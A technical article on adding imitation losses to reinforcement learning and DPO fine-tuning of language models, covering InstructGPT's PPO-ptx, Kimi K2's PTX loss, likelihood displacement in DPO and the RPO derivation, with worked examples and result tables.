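An imitation loss adds a batch of trusted text to each update, alongside the rewarded responses. A KL penalty covers only the prompts used in training, so it can miss damage elsewhere. With an imitation loss, the developer can choose text from the areas they want to guard. For example, a model learning from chat prompts can also train on French prose or program code.

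### Mixing trusted text into each update

InstructGPT's version is called PPO-ptx, because it mixes pretraining text into PPO. Its objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\ln \pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the proxy reward with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. In the second part, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, with no prompt and no reward.

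In each round the policy writes responses to 512 prompts, the reward model scores them, and the code splits the scored responses into eight groups of 64. For each group it computes the PPO gradient and then the gradient of the log-probability of some pretraining passages. It multiplies the second gradient by $\gamma$, adds it to the first and updates the weights. Ouyang and colleagues used eight passages for every response, with $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$. That value of $\gamma$ won't carry over to other code, because it depends on the scale of the reward and on whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens.

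The number of passages matters separately from the coefficient, because a larger sample gives a less noisy gradient. With four passages per response and the same $\gamma$, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. Thirty-two passages seemed to improve human ratings in early tests but made training several times slower. Eight was a compromise, though it still doubled the training time. The largest PPO-ptx run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

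A developer can also set the strength of the imitation loss by changing the mix of examples in each batch. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put fixed text and the model's own scored responses into one buffer and apply the same loss to both. They sample each source at a rate proportional to $f/T$, where $f$ is the share of tokens it should supply and $T$ is the average number of tokens in its examples. For example, if 20% of the tokens should come from documents averaging 2,000 tokens and the rest from responses averaging 500, the rates are proportional to $0.2/2000$ and $0.8/500$, or one document for every 16 responses.

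### Why this is a forward KL divergence

Let $\mu$ be the distribution that the trusted text comes from. The imitation loss equals a forward KL divergence plus a constant, as adding and subtracting $\mu \ln \mu$ shows:

$$-\sum_y \mu(y)\ln\pi(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\ln\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)} - \sum_y \mu(y)\ln\mu(y) = \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) + H(\mu)$$

The constant $H(\mu)$ doesn't affect training, but it is the lowest value the loss can reach. If demonstrators give one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a policy that matches them perfectly still has a loss of 0.673, so a developer learns more from whether the loss is rising than from its level.

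The KL penalty, by contrast, weakens as a response disappears. Suppose the policy's probabilities come from a softmax, which turns a raw score for each response into a probability. For a response $y$, the imitation loss pushes the raw score up by $\gamma(\mu(y) - \pi(y))$. The KL penalty pushes it up by

$$\beta\,\pi(y)\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

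The factor $\pi(y)$ makes this push fade as the response becomes rare. In the four-response example, suppose the policy has collapsed and produces A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1%. If the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, the KL penalty pushes B up by $0.0064\beta$. If demonstrators give B 40% of the time, the imitation loss pushes it up by $0.399\gamma$, about 60 times as strongly when $\beta = \gamma$. Training also has to estimate the KL push from samples, of which only about one in a thousand is B.

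Developers can choose the direction of the divergence and the prompts separately, so they can also measure reverse KL on prompts outside the reward. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) did roughly this in a reinforcement learning method that needs the model to follow several instructions on which it never trains. Without a penalty, the model got worse at following these instructions during training, until the score fell to zero in every run. Penalising divergence from the initial model on those instructions prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra training improved the final score only a little.

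### The four-response example with demonstrations

In the example, the reward model gives A and B a score of 1, C 0 and D 2, although D is the worst response. Now suppose that demonstrators answer the prompt with A 60% of the time and B 40%, and that the objective has an imitation loss but no KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \pi_A + \pi_B + 2\pi_D + \gamma\,(0.6\ln\pi_A + 0.4\ln\pi_B)$$

The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the optimum every response in use has the same marginal value $\lambda$:

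$$1 + \frac{0.6\gamma}{\pi_A} = 1 + \frac{0.4\gamma}{\pi_B} = \lambda, \qquad 2 = \lambda \;\text{ if D is in use}$$

Setting $\lambda = 2$ gives $\pi_A = 0.6\gamma$ and $\pi_B = 0.4\gamma$, which leaves $1-\gamma$ for D. C has a marginal value of 0, so it gets no probability. When $\gamma = 1$, the policy copies the demonstrators exactly.

| $\gamma$ | A | B | C | D | Proxy reward | True reward |
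|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.75 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 or more | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The threshold is 1 because D scores 1 more than A and B. Starting from the demonstrators' distribution, moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ to D increases the expected reward by $\varepsilon$ times this gap and the imitation loss term by $\varepsilon\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is at least as large as the gap, this move doesn't improve the objective. Otherwise the policy moves towards D until the imitation loss added per unit of probability moved, which rises as A and B become less likely, equals the gap.

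Below the threshold, the proxy reward is $2 - \gamma$ and the true reward is $2\gamma - 1$, so raising $\gamma$ by 0.1 lowers the proxy reward by 0.1 and raises the true reward by 0.2. Above the threshold, raising $\gamma$ has no effect. In this example, a KL penalty reached a true reward of at most about 0.86, because it always leaves D some probability.

The imitation loss does better here partly because the demonstrations show that people choose A and B over C and D, information the reference model lacks. The developer still has to guess the size of the reward error. If the reward model had scored D at 3, the gap would be 2, and $\gamma = 1$ would leave D with half the probability and a true reward of zero.

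The imitation loss also preserves faults in the demonstrations. If one demonstration in twenty were C, C would keep a probability of about 2.6% at the point where D vanishes, rising towards 5% as $\gamma$ grew.

The demonstrations also answer the prompt on which the reward is wrong. If the trusted text were about something else, the objective would not penalise D on this prompt, and the optimum would again be to answer D every time. The text could help only indirectly, through the weights that all prompts share. An imitation loss on general text therefore mainly protects against forgetting, and the KL penalty is still needed. Ouyang's team found that even with pretraining text in the mix, human ratings were poor with $\beta$ at 0 and at 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

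### What it did for InstructGPT

InstructGPT's 2022 experiments are still unusually complete because they compare runs with and without the loss under a learned reward. The table gives results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. Each test prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
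| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Training on the reward without pretraining text lowered scores by 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation. Adding the imitation loss recovered all of the SQuAD decline and about three-quarters of the translation decline. Recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. Most of the decline from GPT-3 was already present in the SFT model, before any training on the reward.

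On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues reversed the performance losses with a $\gamma$ of 20 or more, but not by raising the KL coefficient $\beta$, even to 2, a hundred times its usual value. The two penalties differ in both the direction of the divergence and the text on which training measures it, so this comparison can't show which difference caused the result. Ouyang and colleagues attribute it to the text. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, a penalty on the right prompts was enough to prevent collapse, which is consistent with that explanation.

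The protection weakened gradually as training continued. When the team trained the small model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuAD scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Runs with pretraining text were also less sensitive to the learning rate than runs without it, which diverged at higher learning rates.

Adding pretraining text made little difference to how often labellers preferred the model's answers, and their ratings barely changed with $\gamma$. On prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than plain PPO. The loss protects abilities that preference judgements rarely test, so a team that judged its models only by user preference would have seen no reason to double its training time by adding it.

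### Kimi K2 and the models since

The Chinese company Moonshot AI revived the idea with a different kind of text when training Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. According to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), its developers added a "PTX loss" on hand-selected, high-quality samples during reinforcement learning. They wanted to keep the model from forgetting this material and from overfitting to the limited set of training tasks. The rewards combined automatic checks with the model's own comparisons of its answers.

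Kimi K2's reward objective also penalises changes in a response's log-probability relative to the previous version of the policy. Like clipping, this penalty limits each step but not the total drift, so the PTX loss is the only part of the described recipe that ties the policy to a fixed target.

The developers say the loss substantially improved generalisation across domains. Their account of reinforcement learning gives no coefficient, dataset size or comparison with a run without the loss. It is good evidence that a leading laboratory found the method worth using, but it only weakly supports the claim about how much the loss helps.

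*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on the next model, does not mention a PTX loss in its account of reinforcement learning. Its printed objective has only a clipped reward term and a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. This doesn't show whether the developers dropped the loss, because the Kimi K2 report also omits it from the printed objective and introduces it in a later paragraph.

Developers can also protect old abilities before reinforcement learning starts by mixing earlier training data into the SFT stage. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes an SFT mix in which a quarter of the tokens came from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more carefully chosen text. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning also started from SFT models trained on a mix of old and new data, with 10% from pretraining.

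### Choosing the text

Pretraining text is the broadest choice of data for the imitation loss. It needs no labelling and covers abilities that nobody thought to list. But a team that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model often doesn't have its pretraining data and has to substitute other text.

Training on pretraining text also preserves behaviour that the developer wants to remove. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, GPT-3 answered truthfully 31% of the time and PPO 55%, but PPO-ptx, which adds the pretraining loss, did so only 30% of the time. At 175 billion parameters the difference was much smaller, with 76% for PPO and 71% for PPO-ptx. Ouyang and colleagues warn that pretraining text can make some undesirable behaviour more likely, and suggest filtering it for toxic content.

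Demonstrations and hand-picked samples avoid much of this, since a person has checked them. They cover less, and they come from people or other models whose style may be far from the policy's own. Under forward KL, the policy has to give probability to every answer in the set, including phrasings it would never produce. If the demonstrations answer the same prompts that the reward is computed on, they can directly counter a reward error, as in the four-response example.

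The model's own filtered answers are the closest to what it already does. But if they answer the prompts used for reinforcement learning, imitating them does little to regularise. Song and colleagues build on a result for rewards of 0 or 1. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the policy answers prompt $x$ correctly, and $\pi^+$ the policy's distribution over its correct answers. Then

$$\nabla \ln p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^+}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

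The left-hand side is the update that makes a correct answer more likely, and the right-hand side is the update that imitates the policy's own correct answers. Because the two are equal, imitating fresh correct answers to the training prompts mostly repeats the reward term. Ordinary policy-gradient training has the same target but gives more weight to prompts the policy already answers well.

To protect old abilities, the answers must come from prompts that the current reward does not cover. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this in supervised training on a sequence of tasks, with no reinforcement learning. Replay means mixing material from earlier tasks into training on later ones. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 13.9 points on earlier tasks. It lost 0.65 points when replayed answers that the model itself had written made up 10% of the data, and 2.3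 points when they made up 1%. The 1% result was 46% better than ordinary replay of the original training answers, which implies that ordinary replay lost about 4.2 points. Even a small amount of old data therefore prevented most of the loss, and using the model's own answers reduced it further.

The paper concludes that using the model's own answers matters more than how good those answers are. But replaying the model's low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay in every case, so filtering for quality evidently matters too.

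When training mixes several kinds of old data, it needs a weight for each. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, propose a method called RECAP that adjusts these weights during the run. For each of $K$ objectives it computes a score $s_k$ from how fast the loss has been falling and how much it fluctuates, and then sets

$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

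An objective that has stopped improving and no longer fluctuates loses weight to the others. The default temperature $T = 5$ keeps the adjustment small. For example, two objectives with scores of 1.0 and 1.5 get weights of 0.95 and 1.05.

### Whether reinforcement learning needs the loss at all

Recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training, which would make an imitation loss less necessary. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured how accuracy changed on the others, including mathematics and safety tests. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a larger Llama model, while the reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a verifiable reward.

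| Model and target task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
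| Qwen 7B, number puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO lost almost nothing elsewhere, except for Llama on instruction following. The source of the training answers mattered more than the KL penalty. Removing the penalty left the balance between gain and loss about the same in every case except Llama on instruction following. Supervised training on correct answers that the initial model had written still caused severe forgetting. The forgetting was mild or absent when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, which approximates on-policy training (training on answers from the current policy).

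Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a similar result and offered an explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a correctness reward and no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning left older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised training reached similar accuracy on the new task but weakened older abilities much more. Forgetting increased with the forward KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

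They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when the reward is 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the perfect policy closest to its starting point. In the four-response example, if the reward were correct and gave 1 to A and B and 0 to the rest, that policy would keep A and B at their original ratio, 0.625 to 0.375, and its KL divergence from the reference would be 0.22. Supervised training on a demonstrator who always writes B would also produce a perfect policy, but its divergence would be 1.20.

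In the image experiment, Shenfeld's team could calculate the labels that gave perfect accuracy with the least divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the answers a model trains on seem to matter more than the algorithm. Chen and colleagues agree about on-policy data but report that divergence didn't always track forgetting in their experiments. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that supervised training quickly created specialised internal features, whereas reinforcement learning largely preserved the existing ones.

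An imitation loss prevents forgetting, while supervised training with the same formula causes it, because the two use different text. The supervised runs imitated only answers to the new task. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated policy that has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Forward KL training moved probability away from the old peak, but all of its data came from the new one. PPO-ptx supplies data from the old peak. The results therefore suggest that on-policy training may leave an imitation loss less forgetting to correct, but they don't show that the loss is harmful.

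*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports this reading with a run that trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and supervised losses in parallel. The model kept its other abilities as well as a model trained by reinforcement learning alone did, while every recipe with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points. Imitating new answers alongside reinforcement learning did no visible damage, but it gave no extra protection.

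On-policy training does not guarantee that a model keeps its earlier abilities. InstructGPT was trained with on-policy PPO and a KL penalty, and it still lost 18 points on SQuAD. Its reward came from a learned model of preferences, whereas Chen's and Shenfeld's teams used correctness checks in their experiments. The theorem about the closest perfect policy does not guarantee a good policy when the reward is wrong. When D is scored at 2, for example, the closest policy with the highest reward always answers D.

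Forgetting can also occur with verifiable rewards. Phan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on reasoning rewards alone, and its performance on a perception task fell by 7%, dropping below the original model's after about 100 updates. When they replayed general data with RECAP, performance on that task rose by 2%. Some of the replayed data had its own reward, such as a score for locating objects in an image, and some used an imitation loss, so the result supports replay in general more than any one form of it.

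Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can also improve performance on another. In *Kimi K2.5*, reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised text-only scores from 84.7 to 86.4 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and from 84.3 to 86.4 on the hard science test GPQA-Diamond. The developers suggest that the visual tasks exercised skills that the text tests also need, such as extracting structured information. If an old ability can be checked reliably, adding it to the rewarded tasks may protect it better than imitating old text.

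For a short on-policy run with a verifiable reward, it is reasonable to start without an imitation loss and test the model's earlier abilities during training. The case for including one is stronger with a learned reward, or in a long run on a narrow set of tasks. Of the systems discussed here that were trained on learned preferences, only InstructGPT was compared directly with and without the loss, and its largest model learned from 31,000 prompts in a single reinforcement learning stage. No one has measured how much the loss would add to the much longer and more varied training of current models.

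## Add an imitation loss when training directly on preference pairs

The direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss can fall while the policy becomes less likely to give the preferred response. The usual remedy is to add an imitation loss on the preferred responses. Unlike InstructGPT's loss on pretraining text, this term uses text from the preference pairs, so it mainly limits errors on the training prompts and does less to prevent forgetting.

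### A loss that counts only the margin

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward, with $Z$ as the normalising constant, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Every policy is therefore the optimal policy for some reward, so a developer can fit the policy to preference pairs as if it were the reward model. In the Bradley-Terry loss the $Z$ terms cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt:

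$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is the policy's implicit reward. The loss depends only on the margin between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1.

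| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Intended result | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 | $2.30\beta$ |
| Unintended result | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.959 | $2.30\beta$ |

The last two policies have the same loss, although one gives the preferred response 80% of the time and the other 4%. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the logarithm also favours lowering the rejected response's probability. Halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the margin as much as doubling the preferred response's probability from 0.4 to 0.8.

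*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO also sharply lowered the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses on test data.

Some decline in the likelihood of preferred responses is to be expected. For text sampled from the reference model, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative for any policy other than the reference. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that used this identity to argue that DPO must cause this decline. Strictly, the identity covers only preferred responses that are typical samples from the reference, but many developers first fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses, which makes them close to typical. Whether the decline is a problem therefore depends on which responses gain the probability.

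### One comparison and an unseen bad response

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a dataset of one comparison, in which a labeller preferred $a$ to $b$. The worst response, $c$, does not appear in the data.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
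| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The optimum with an imitation loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since $a$ and $b$ have equal reference probabilities, the DPO loss simplifies to

$$\ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever the policy assigns no probability to $b$ and some to $a$, no matter how much it assigns to $c$. A policy that is worse than the reference can therefore have zero loss.

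The KL penalty built into DPO doesn't help. The policy in the third row has an implicit reward of $0.11\beta$ for $a$ and $1.61\beta$ for $c$. It is the correct KL-penalised optimum for a reward that ranks $c$ above $a$, and a single comparison between $a$ and $b$ cannot rule out that reward. Adding $-\gamma\ln\pi(a)$ removes this ambiguity, because the term is smallest when $a$ has all the probability. Any positive $\gamma$ gives the same optimum here, whereas in reinforcement learning the imitation loss had to outweigh the extra reward that a bad response earned.

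The example shows an outcome that the loss allows, but training may not reach it. If each response had its own independent raw score, gradient descent would raise the score of $a$, lower that of $b$ and leave that of $c$ unchanged. The probability of $a$ would then rise towards 1 even without an imitation loss. A real model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so training can lower the probability of the preferred response.

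### How training lowers the preferred response

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this loss of probability "likelihood displacement". They used DPO to train models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred and rejected answers were each one token long. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

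This happens because of how a model scores tokens. The model turns the prompt into a hidden vector $h$, and each token's raw score is the inner product of $h$ with that token's vector. DPO moves $h$ in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Any other token whose vector points in that direction also gets a higher score.

To illustrate the effect, suppose the token vectors are $(-1,1)$ for "No", $(-2,0)$ for "Never" and $(1,0)$ for "Yes", and $h$ starts at $(-1,2)$. DPO moves $h$ along $(-1,1)-(-2,0) = (1,1)$.

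| Multiples of (1,1) added to $h$ | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Log-probability gap, "No" over "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 11 |

The DPO loss improves at every row. "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving $h$ away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes". At first the probability of the preferred answer, "No", rises, but once the probability of "Never" is close to zero, "Yes" gains at the expense of "No". Real training also changes the token vectors. Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ stayed fixed and only those vectors changed, the probability of a one-token preferred answer could not fall.

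For longer responses they derive a similarity score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sums of the hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected responses:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

A higher score means more similar responses and, in theory, more displacement. To test this, the team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking. Subsets with higher scores produced more displacement in every case. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict displacement.

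An imitation loss directly counteracts the fall. For a single pair whose responses start with different tokens, Razin and colleagues prove that it adds $\gamma\,\|\nabla\ln\pi(y_w)\|^2$ to the rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes. In the last row of the made-up case, if only $h$ moves, this squared norm is 2.67, and DPO lowers the log-probability at 0.73 times DPO's gradient weight. A $\gamma$ above about 0.27 times that weight would make the log-probability of "No" start rising again.

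They also tested an imitation loss in a setting where displacement is harmful. For each unsafe prompt, they paired two of the model's own answers, preferring refusals to other answers. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so they used a reward model to choose the preferred one. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the training was meant only to make them refuse.

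Adding an imitation loss prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. So if a dataset contains many near-identical pairs, removing them is a better first step than adding a regulariser.

### From an adversarial reward to an imitation loss

Liu and colleagues reach the same loss by a different route, as protection against errors in the reward. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), starts by choosing the policy that does best against the least favourable reward that still fits the data. With the prompt left out for brevity, the problem is

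$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(y) - r(y_0) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + L_D(r)\Big\}$$

$L_D(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward $r$ on the preference pairs, and $\eta$ sets the weight of pessimism relative to this loss. The inner minimisation searches for a reward that fits the labels but gives the policy's responses low scores. In the three-response case, the reward for $c$ does not affect $L_D$, so the minimisation gives $c$ the lowest reward allowed, and a policy that produces $c$ scores poorly. The formula subtracts the reward of a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because preference pairs determine only differences in reward.

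Solving this directly would require finding a new worst-case reward for every candidate policy. The derivation avoids this search by exchanging the minimum and the maximum. In general the order matters, but by a minimax theorem the two versions are equal if the objective is concave in the policy, the set of candidate rewards is compact, and the objective behaves like a convex function over that set. The first condition holds because, for a fixed reward, the objective is linear in the policy minus a KL term. The KL term also makes the best policy for each reward unique, which guarantees that the policy found after the exchange solves the original problem.

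After the exchange, the inner problem is ordinary KL-penalised training on a fixed reward, whose best value is $\beta\ln Z_r$. That leaves

$$\min_r \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\ln Z_r - r(y_0)\big] + L_D(r)\Big\}$$

As in DPO, one can now write the reward in terms of its own optimal policy $\pi_r$, so that $r(y_0) = \beta\ln\big(\pi_r(y_0)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)\big) + \beta\ln Z_r$. The two $\ln Z_r$ terms cancel, $L_D$ becomes the DPO loss, and the reference probability of $y_0$ is a constant. The result is

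$$L_{\text{RPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\ln\pi(y_0)\big]$$

The second term, with coefficient $\gamma = \eta\beta$, is an imitation loss on the baseline's responses, which equals a forward KL divergence plus a constant. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, but the derivation also allows others, such as responses from the initial model.

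### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee compares the trained policy with some target policy $\pi$, and requires the data to cover that target. For any candidate reward $r$, let $\Delta_r$ be its error in judging the reward gap between two responses. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest value, over all candidate rewards, of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\Delta_r^2\big]}}$$

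or zero if that is negative. The assumption is that $C$ is finite, so a reward that is accurate on the dataset's pairs cannot badly overstate or understate the target. In the three-response case, a reward can be right about $a$ and $b$ and wrong about $c$. If the target always answers $c$, the denominator can be zero while the error on $c$ is large, so $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. If the target always answers $a$, $C$ is zero. The data need not cover bad responses, which is the main strength of the result. But if $c$ had in fact been the best response, the method would have avoided it just the same.

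With $N$ preference pairs and rewards between 0 and $R$, the trained policy's true reward falls short of the target's by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt N}$$

with high probability, where $\iota$ grows with the complexity of the set of candidate rewards. Halving the bound takes four times as much data. The theorem sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so the imitation coefficient shrinks as $1/N$: with more comparisons, there is less uncertainty to guard against.

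The constants are too large for the bound to be very informative about a real run. With $R = 5$, $C = 1$, $\iota = 1$ and a target equal to the reference, the bound drops below the largest possible shortfall only after about 30 million pairs. Exchanging the minimum and maximum also may not be valid in practice, because the convexity condition it requires holds for linear reward functions but may fail for the rewards that a particular neural network can represent. The derivation gives a good reason to expect imitation to help, but does not guarantee how much it will help.

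### Whether β only scales the gradient

Liu and colleagues argue that raising $\beta$ cannot replace the imitation loss, because $\beta$ changes only the size of the gradient and imitation changes its direction. For one pair, gradient descent on the combined loss updates the model along

$$\beta s\,\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y_w) - \nabla\ln\pi(y_l)\big] + \gamma\,\nabla\ln\pi(y_w), \qquad s = \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)$$

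They are right for a single pair at a given moment, because the bracket doesn't contain $\beta$ and $\beta s$ is just a number. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this number as a learning rate that changes as the margin grows.

The claim fails for a batch of pairs. If the policy separates one pair no better than the reference does and another by 20 nats more than the reference does, the first pair counts 1.1 times as much as the second at $\beta = 0.01$, 4.2 times as much at $\beta = 0.1$, and about 11,000 times as much at $\beta = 0.5$. Each pair's gradient has its own direction, so changing the pairs' relative weights changes the direction of the total gradient.

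$\beta$ also affects where training stops when labellers disagree. If 73% of them prefer one response to another, the average DPO gradient for that pair is zero when the log-probability gap has moved $1/\beta$ nats from its value under the reference model. That is 1 nat at $\beta = 1$ and 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$.

The choice of $\beta$ matters, as experiments other than Liu's show. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on pairs built from correct and incorrect answers. The model's accuracy on the school maths test GSM8K was 81.7% at $\beta = 0.01$, 83.9% at 0.1 and 82.8% at 0.5. If $\beta$ only scaled the gradient, it would hardly matter in Liu's experiments, because their optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient.

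With noisier labels, the best $\beta$ can be far higher. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), where the model judged its own answers, accuracy was 5.06% with the usual $\beta = 0.1$ and 13.56% in the best configuration, which used $\beta = 5$. Other settings, such as the learning rate, may explain part of the difference. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training at $\beta = 0.5$.

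A narrower version of the claim is still true. However large $\beta$ is, each pair contributes only a difference between the preferred and rejected responses, so the DPO loss has the same set of solutions in the three-response case. An imitation loss adds an update towards the preferred response that does not depend on the rejected one.

### The experiment with two model series

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two series of models with about 7 billion parameters. One started from a fine-tuned Mistral model and used UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. The other started from a fine-tuned Gemma model and used a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs. RPO and DPO shared all other settings, and $\eta$ was 0.005. GPT-4 then compared the RPO and DPO models' answers to held-out prompts from the same datasets, with 150 usable judgements per series.

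| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of RPO over DPO | | 56.0% | | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.278 | 7.381 | 7.688 | 7.916 |
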